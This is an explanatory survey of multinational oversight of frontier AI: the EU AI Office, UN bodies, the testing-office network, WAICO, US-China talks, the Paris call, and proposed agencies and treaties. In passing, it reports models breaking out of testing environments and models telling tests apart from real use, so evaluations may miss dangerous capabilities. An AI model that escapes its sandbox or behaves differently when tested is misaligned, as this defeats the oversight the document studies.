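# Multinational oversight bodies for advanced AI development: authority, capacity and access to information

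## What an oversight body for AI development is for

A multinational oversight body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an organisation of several states that monitors, evaluates or restricts the development of AI. It can take any legal form, from a treaty organisation with its own inspectors to a loose network of government testing offices. Such a body would mainly oversee frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Current frontier models write software, answer specialist questions in science and law, and increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision.

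The best-known version of the idea dates from spring 2023, when three co-founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea, but Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that within a year the search for a single institution had faded. Calls for international action have since grown louder. In September 2026, after OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments, UN human rights chief Volker Türk published an open letter. In the passages that appear in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wrote that no country could govern the technology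 alone and that self-regulation by the companies was welcome but nowhere near sufficient.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what an outsider can see

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In the next stage, pre-training, they feed the data through a neural network and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. A training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform.

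In the third stage, post-training, the developer refines this base model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It alternates this with evaluations, which test what the model can do or tends to do. In the fourth stage, the developer turns the model into a product by adding a chat interface, web access, filters and other tools. It can then deploy the product internally, for its own staff, or externally, for customers and the public. After deployment, the developer monitors and updates the system.

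Pre-training is probably the easiest of these stages to notice from outside, because it needs a large building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which an observer can find without the company's help. But observing a data centre reveals very little about what the model inside it can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements also now come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from the size of the model alone. A body that watched only for giant training runs would therefore miss a growing share of the progress.

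Evaluations give a more direct view, if the company gives outsiders access. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes (AISIs), offices that test advanced models. Some now have other names, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But test results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so the tests could miss a dangerous capability.

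Outsiders know least about models that companies use internally and have not released. After an external release, anyone with an account can test the system, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can examine its internals. But nobody can recall published weights, so the public can examine a model most closely only after most of the chance to prevent harm has passed. To examine a model earlier, an overseer needs either the developer's consent or the legal power to require access. Voluntary disclosure is not filling this gap. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic details such as dataset size and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, which is one reason to give the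 information to a body bound by confidentiality rather than publish it.

### Why a national regulator may not be enough

A national regulator could do all of this within its own borders, but most states are not host states, meaning those with a frontier developer or its data centres in their jurisdiction. A regulator elsewhere can restrict the sale or use of a finished model but has no access to the company that trained it, even though the model can still harm its citizens. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out that someone in one country can misuse a model against targets in another, and gave the examples of dangerous chemicals and of malicious code that threatens critical infrastructure. They concluded that national rules may fail to manage the risks even inside the states that adopt them.

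The other reason is rivalry between states. A state that slows its own developers gives something up, and may gain nothing if a competitor carries on. Ho and colleagues noted that people already used national competitiveness as an argument against regulating AI, and expected the pressure to grow. Türk had the same worry, particularly about the United States and China, and asked them to align their approaches so that competition would not lower standards. This worry has some theoretical support. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues. In that model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and investment in safety can even raise the risk because it encourages them to deploy less mature systems sooner.

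One could object that this calls for good American and Chinese laws rather than an international body. Türk himself puts the first duty on host states, which he says should make companies report serious incidents and should verify what AI systems can do. If Washington and Beijing both regulated strictly, and each believed that the other did, an international body would have much less to do, though the rest of the world might still want a say. But neither government is likely to take the other's word for it, so they would need verification, which means checking whether a state or company has kept a commitment, using evidence beyond its own word. The same rivalry can also make states wary of verification. Ho and colleagues observed that states may hesitate to join a strict agreement because others might cheat in secret, and may also fear that inspectors would carry secrets to an adversary.

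### A concentrated field

Oversight looks more practicable because few organisations can afford to build a leading system from scratch, and nearly all of them depend on the same chips. Building such a system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Stanford HAI counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, and companies produced more than 90% of the world's total. Nvidia, an American firm, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

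*Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including Chinese-made chips. By Epoch AI's count, which does not capture every owner, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

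So a handful of access agreements could cover most of the frontier, but if the United States refused access, the body would lose most of what it could inspect. The United States is the clearest example of a dominant member, meaning one whose companies, chips, money or intelligence the body cannot do without. China is the other, and the compute figures understate its importance. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% (Stanford HAI, 2026), and a year earlier a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had briefly drawn level. A body without China would miss one of the two leading groups of developers. Taiwan has no seat at the United Nations, so a body modelled on the UN would need a special arrangement to follow chips from the factory where most of them are made.

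It is uncertain how long the concentration will last, and chips are an imperfect guide to it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Epoch AI points out in a separate analysis that much of the world's AI compute is unconnected to the top developers, so an inspector who counts chips will spend a lot of time on sites that train no frontier model. Capability also spreads beyond the top developers. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, speeds this up, though it cannot by itself push the frontier forward. The group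 at the frontier may stay small for years while the number of actors who can reproduce last year's dangerous capability keeps growing, and concentration helps an oversight body much less with those actors than with the frontier group.

### What a body could do

Most later discussion of an oversight body's functions fits the scheme of Ho and colleagues, a group from universities and from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the developers that such a body would oversee. Four of the scheme's eight functions concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models. Ho and colleagues grouped the eight functions into four model institutions, each with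 precedents.

- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Ho and colleagues thought the aim worthwhile in most circumstances but doubted that a politically representative panel could reach agreement on so young a subject.
- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help states to adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IAEA.
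- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would develop or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it, roughly as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. The difficulty is sharing useful systems without also spreading dangerous ones.
- An *AI Safety Project* would gather researchers and computing resources for work on safety, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN. It could struggle to get access to the companies' models, and might draw safety researchers away from the places where they are most useful.

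Oversight in the strict sense falls almost entirely to the second institution, and its forms differ greatly in how intrusive they are. The mildest is the declaration, a state's or company's own report to the body about its sites, chips, training runs or models. A somewhat stronger form is used in aviation and shipping, where an international organisation monitors whether governments have adopted the right rules and sometimes whether they enforce them. Detecting and inspecting large data centres would be stronger still. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder with each step. Yet when they matched eight functions to problems, the only two they marked as definitely needed against geopolitical rivalry were the most intrusive, monitoring and the control of inputs. For input control, they could cite in 2023 the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls against China, which are a means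 of pursuing the rivalry and do little to reduce it. They listed no existing international effort for monitoring.

The Carnegie Endowment paper argued against giving all these functions to one organisation and predicted a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the others. This is plausible for science and standards, where a second opinion does little harm and a small group can move faster than the whole UN. It seems less suitable for inspection. The paper warned that patchworks let dissatisfied states look for a friendlier forum, and inspection does little to constrain a state that can choose its inspector.

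### The nuclear and chemical inspectorates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards. Each of these states declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring, sampling, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. The inspectors belong to the secretariat, the agency's permanent professional staff, which is separate from the member states' delegates who govern the agency. They also use third-party information, which is information about one state provided by another state or organisation, often from intelligence services. The checks serve every member that wants assurance about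 its neighbours, but the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) open only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and has 193 member states. The convention bans chemical weapons for all members, including the great powers. Members had to declare their stockpiles and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. The OPCW also inspects commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, so it has long had to deal with private firms and their trade secrets. A member that suspects another of violating the convention can request a challenge inspection of the suspected site at short notice.

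Proposals for AI oversight bodies usually take the IAEA as their model, mostly because chips, somewhat like fissile material, are a scarce physical input that inspectors can count. The OPCW is a closer model for who gets inspected, because an AI body would have to inspect the leaders first, whereas the IAEA spends most of its effort on states without nuclear weapons. Hatz's review adds that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is harder to detect than nuclear technology, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. She argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it also helps to know which nuclear arrangements would not work for AI. The standard example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed to put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, on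 one reading because it saw the plan as a scheme to make American dominance permanent. The United States has 72% of recent compute and China has 10%, so China could easily see a proposal to freeze AI development at its current level in the same way.

Whether an oversight body for AI could work depends on its authority, capacity and access to information, and having one of these does not guarantee the others. Its authority depends on whether its members give it a legal right to demand a declaration, enter a data centre or order a halt, and on who can block those decisions. It also needs enough staff, money and computing equipment to test a model that a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars building. Even with full legal powers and staff, it cannot act on a training run it doesn't know about, and it would rely mostly on developers and their host states for that information.

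## The bodies that exist and the powers they hold

The seven arrangements in the table come closest to multinational oversight of advanced AI as of December 2026. Only the European Commission's AI Office can order a developer to hand over information or take a model off the market, and its orders apply only to the EU market. The other six gather evidence, compare testing methods or bring governments together to talk.

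| Arrangement | Founding instrument | Members | Main absentees | May demand | May forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act of 2024, an EU regulation | 27 EU states | United States, China, United Kingdom | Documents, information and access to general-purpose models on the EU market | Supply of a model in the EU |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly resolution of August 2025 | 40 experts, who do not represent governments | States have no seats | Nothing | Nothing |
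| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Open to all UN members | None formally | Nothing | Nothing |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Joint mission statement of November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | China, India, Russia | Nothing | Nothing |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement of 16 July 2026; entry into force unconfirmed | 29 signatories, among them China, Russia and Brazil | United States, all EU states, United Kingdom, Japan, India | No known power | No known power |
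| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Summit understanding of September 2026 | United States, China | All other states | Nothing so far defined | Nothing |
| Paris call | Non-binding declaration of 9 November 2026 | States and AI companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Nothing enforceable | Nothing |

### The AI Office of the European Commission

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all member states. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the office and for companies that build on their models, but the Act exempts most open-source models from these documentation requirements.

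Heavier duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", which roughly means capabilities advanced enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The open-source exemption does not cover such a model. The Act presumes this risk once training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that line, or of learning that it will cross it, so notice may be due while the model is still in training. None of the other arrangements in the table requires a company to declare a training run. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

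Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It would normally begin by requesting documents. If these don't settle whether the provider complies, or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists has warned of a systemic risk, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, for the evaluation. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider refuses access or ignores such an order, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

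These powers are strong on paper, but they depend on the company wanting to sell in Europe. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, and exempts military and national security uses altogether. Its preamble also leaves out models used purely for internal processes that are not needed to serve customers and do not affect people's rights. So if an American company trained a dangerous model in Texas and gave it only to its own researchers, the AI Office would have a weak claim to see it. The provisions on general-purpose models also do not include a right to enter a data centre or halt a training run. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

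The AI Office is still the best evidence that several states can together hold legal power over frontier developers, most of them foreign. The EU could give it that power because the EU already had a common market, a court and an executive that could issue binding decisions. No global body starts with these. A developer could also accept exclusion from the EU market and keep developing AI if it or its government valued an early lead more than European sales.

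### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025 and gave neither any power over companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, without prescribing policy. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the panel's 40 experts began a three-year term on 12 February 2026. The General Assembly had appointed them over the objection of the United States. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and other interested parties, and first met in Geneva in July 2026.

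The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the Geneva meeting. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the Panel's main message to governments is that policymakers need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that on its present course humanity would miss the promised gains.

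The Panel finished its first report in less than five months, which is slight evidence against Ho and colleagues' doubt that such a panel could reach agreement. But agreeing that the evidence is uncertain is easier than agreeing that a particular model is too dangerous to release, a judgment the Panel has no mandate to make. The Panel also has no right to see companies' unpublished test results, so it learns about a frontier model mostly from what the developer and outside researchers choose to publish.

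The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but members later divided over a Russian draft on supporting the two bodies. The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved the draft on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and Brazil, India and China among those in favour. The draft confirms a central role for the UN. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries, and does not cover military uses.

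Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and most of what it reports about motives comes from the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov, who accused Western countries of using pretexts to delay decisions. Western delegations may simply have disliked the sponsor or the language on technology sharing. A less tactical explanation is that the two sides see the risks of AI differently. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, starts from this difference between governments in the developing world and the few countries that lead AI development. A country with no frontier developer may see exclusion from the technology as a more immediate danger than loss of control over it.

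The plenary is due to vote on the draft in December, as Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports. Adopting it would change little for oversight, because a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation and could not give the Panel a right to companies' data.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres used a special summit on AI safety in Barbados to ask for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wanted it by next year, backed by independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor would have to carry it through.

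### The network of testing offices

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government offices that test models. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British government announced the new name and its own new role as Network Coordinator in December 2025, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety" and lists measurement first, which describes the Network's work fairly well. The Network has no treaty, and it cannot require a company to submit a model or a member to share a result.

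The members have run three joint tests. The first accompanied the founding meeting in November 2024. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had published. They tested it for general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucination", which means inventing facts that are not in a text the model has been given. They found that small differences in their methods could change the results.

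The second exercise, led by Singapore's institute in early 2025, tested whether a model's safeguards hold up outside English. The testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. A language model and human annotators both graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the automated grader's reliability also varied. A tester who relied on an automated grader alone could therefore pass a model in one language on weaker evidence than in another.

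In the third exercise, in mid-2025, the members turned to testing AI agents. Singapore led one strand, on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and the UK led another on cybersecurity. They ran open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. The purpose was to learn how to conduct such tests, so the exercise provides little evidence of how dangerous any of the models were.

The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises include every member of the Network except the United States. China has never been a member, so the two states with the leading developers were both missing from the Network's most substantial joint work. The first two exercises used open-weight models, which the testers could study without a developer's permission. This was convenient for a study of method, but it avoided the hardest part of overseeing a frontier model, which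 is getting that permission.

The results are still useful to any future inspectorate. If two teams can test the same model and get different results because they used different settings or graders, a state accused on the basis of a test will dispute it. The Network has started to address this problem. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, it presented its first guidance document, which the UK AI Security Institute summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on defining a test's purpose, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and logging and debugging runs. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a careless tester will underestimate a capable model.

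Some of the harder questions are still open, including how much to disclose about evaluations. Canada's institute has argued for as much transparency as possible, while withholding details that could help someone misuse a model, such as test data on chemical or biological hazards. Friendly institutes can manage this trade-off, but the United States and China would probably each most want to see the details the other withheld. The Network plans to work next on guidance on agents.

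### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, and will promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair.

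As of December 2026, WAICO's entry into force is unconfirmed. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as formally established, but a treaty organisation normally comes into being only when enough signatories have ratified its founding agreement. The same account places WAICO outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing and the agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter.

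Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Pakistan and Malaysia among the signatories, but not India, Japan or any EU country. Kenya is the only WAICO signatory that also belongs to the Network.

WAICO's published aims centre on development and access, and include no right to inspect, demand test results or forbid anything. At the conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. In its focus on development and access, WAICO resembles the *Frontier AI Collaborative* of Ho and colleagues. China is the only signatory with developers at the frontier. If the members gave WAICO powers of inspection, the only frontier companies it could inspect would therefore be Chinese, and it would depend on China, its founder and host,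 for access to them.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed with each other

The bilateral dialogue between the two dominant members, the United States and China, is important despite its thin content because no other arrangement includes both as parties to commitments on AI risk. It came out of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarised the White House fact sheet, which said the two governments would hold talks on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and meet again by November. They would also open a channel for warning each other about incidents, but the fact sheet did not make clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

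According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that the dialogue existed and that the two countries "are establishing" the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be new, since Chinese and American testing offices have no shared forum in the Network. However, sharing practices is much less than sharing results, and it would not show either side what the other's best unreleased model can do.

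Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision by AI and to bar it from acting autonomously in major military actions. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's includes a specific restriction on military use. That restriction would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

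If the understanding holds, it covers military AI, which the other arrangements mostly avoid. The AI Act exempts military systems, the Russian draft at the UN leaves them out, and 72news.ru reports that UN discussions on regulating AI weapons have been delayed until 2028.

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new limits on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The dialogue currently depends heavily on the two leaders' personal relationship and has no secretariat to keep it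 going if that relationship worsens.

### The Paris call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Companies signed the resulting declaration, the Paris call, alongside states, which distinguishes it from the other arrangements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

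Other lists of signatories differ. In *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted six countries and ten companies, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The declaration stayed open for more signatures. Two weeks later, Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Bessent took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta.

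The declaration's most substantial promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", a stage the AI Act mostly leaves unregulated. But the companies control these mechanisms, and the declaration gives no outsider the right to decide when to use them. The promise on testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company could comply without giving evaluators any more access than it does now.

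Governments promise whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns. All signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The text leaves oversight itself to national authorities.

Critics focused on enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". BetaKit doubted that the commitments could achieve much without the United States and China.

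These criticisms seem right about the declaration as it stands. Macron has since argued, in a video message to the Barbados summit, that agreement to its principles should be a condition for access to markets, which would give it some force. The AI Act already works this way. If more of the signatory states made this condition law, Google and Meta would have a commercial reason to comply whatever Washington thought of the call. This group of states would be larger than the EU, but the condition would still not affect a developer that does not sell its model.

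### The American and Chinese positions on global governance

The United States opposes a global authority over AI on principle. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg rejected a global framework in June 2026 and argued that governments should treat AI primarily as an opportunity. Trump repeated the rejection at the General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" and promising not to stifle a technology he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution. A day later his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI must not drift towards global governance.

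The American officials gave more than one reason, and the reasons are not equally good. Kratsios made a democratic argument. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he said that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. This is a reasonable objection to a distant, unelected regulator, but American models can also harm people in other countries, who have no vote in Congress. And later that month, Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that, according to The Brussels Times, focused mainly on self-regulation.

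Trump's own reason was the American lead. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters after the summit with Xi, as quoted in The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Whether this is a good reason depends on the size of the lead, which is very large in compute but small in the performance of the best models. A country with a secure lead gives away secrets when it lets inspectors in, while one with a narrow lead has more to gain because inspections would also show it what its competitor is doing.

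In its diplomatic statements, China supports global governance of AI. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same Security Council meeting that states should soon form a "consensus-based global governance framework" in which the UN plays an important role. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. He also warned that exclusive technology clubs would split technical standards and endanger global security. His immediate target was Pax Silica, an American initiative to make Western supply chains for AI and chips less dependent on China. Fu also wanted technology giants to submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

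Beijing's support has limits. China did not join the more than 20 leaders who asked UN members in September to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. In a framework that needs consensus, any participant, including China, can block a rule. According to these outlets, Fu spoke about access, standards and the conduct of companies, but did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. As long as the United States refuses any global authority, China can endorse one without deciding how much of its own industry it would open to inspection.

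## Proposed bodies and the authority they would have

No existing multinational arrangement outside the EU can prohibit an AI developer from doing anything. The authority proposed for new bodies ranges from setting standards and calling meetings to stopping anyone from training a model as large as today's leading ones.

### Standards, meetings and forums

In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. The institution could not stop a developer by itself, because its standards would bind a company only once the company's government made them law. "Enabling" verification could mean anything from publishing methods to sending inspectors. The power to convene states would be useful because a threshold fixed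 in advance makes it harder for governments to put off an awkward meeting. But someone has to report that a model has crossed the threshold, and the developer will usually be the first to know.

In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international body able to slow AI development. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum led by the United States. The United States could convene a forum without giving up any control over its own industry, but a body able to slow development would need power over American companies, including OpenAI, that only the United States could grant. American leadership of the forum would at least ensure that the country with most of the world's AI compute took part. It would also put the United States in charge of judging its own companies, and China is unlikely to accept limits from a forum led by its main rival. The forum currently looks much more likely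 than a body able to slow development, because the Trump administration rejects global governance of AI on principle.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the companies to national regulators. The proposal's main model is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ban an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of the international standards. China and the EU have related rules, so a country that wants its airlines to reach the largest markets has to regulate them properly.

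In the AI version, each member state would license the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold; Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also license companies that train large models and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Before a training run, a developer would describe its plans to its national regulator, including the data and hardware. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. The international organisation would check whether the state had adopted such laws and could enforce them. At a state's request, it could also monitor companies directly, which would help countries too small to build their own regulator. The home state would still impose any penalties.

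Members would refuse products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues suggested requiring states to adopt these restrictions in order to be certified. Normally a state has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each state hopes that another will do it. If the punishment is already in national law, a government needs political will to avoid imposing it. They acknowledged that if one major market left, others could follow until little of the arrangement remained.

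This design requires less consent from states than most. They could set it up without a treaty that gives an international body specific powers, and foreign inspectors would not have to enter American or Chinese laboratories. But most of what the organisation knew about a frontier model would be what the national regulator chose to pass on. Trager and colleagues wanted audits to cover results as well as laws, as they do at the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' controls on money laundering against eleven outcomes. Such audits would expose an incompetent regulator but would be less likely to expose a competent one that was lenient with a single favoured company. The design also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services.

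### An agency backed by control of chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would examine developers and data centres directly. The agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, promote access to the technology. It would grow out of the network of testing offices and the international AI summits. At first it would check little more than whether companies had published what they promised. It would later monitor chips remotely, and auditors would visit data centres only in the last stage. Belfield thought building such institutions might take years or decades. The IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, about thirteen years after its founding.

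National regulators would keep the power to halt a training run and might eventually have to approve the largest runs in advance. To put pressure on states to comply, members of a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear exports. A state could not avoid the restriction for long by stockpiling, because the chips go out of date within years or even months. The restriction would apply only to the most advanced AI chips, which make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

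Belfield's proposal builds on national regulation that has since become less certain. When he wrote, the Biden administration required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but Trump's 2026 agreement with technology executives relies mainly on self-regulation. A chip embargo is also a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. It would give the agency the most leverage over importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which have little frontier development to inspect and which Belfield expected to resent the embargo.

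### A network that could order a pause

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would set a compute threshold above which developers would have to accept audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development above the threshold if it judged the risks unacceptable.

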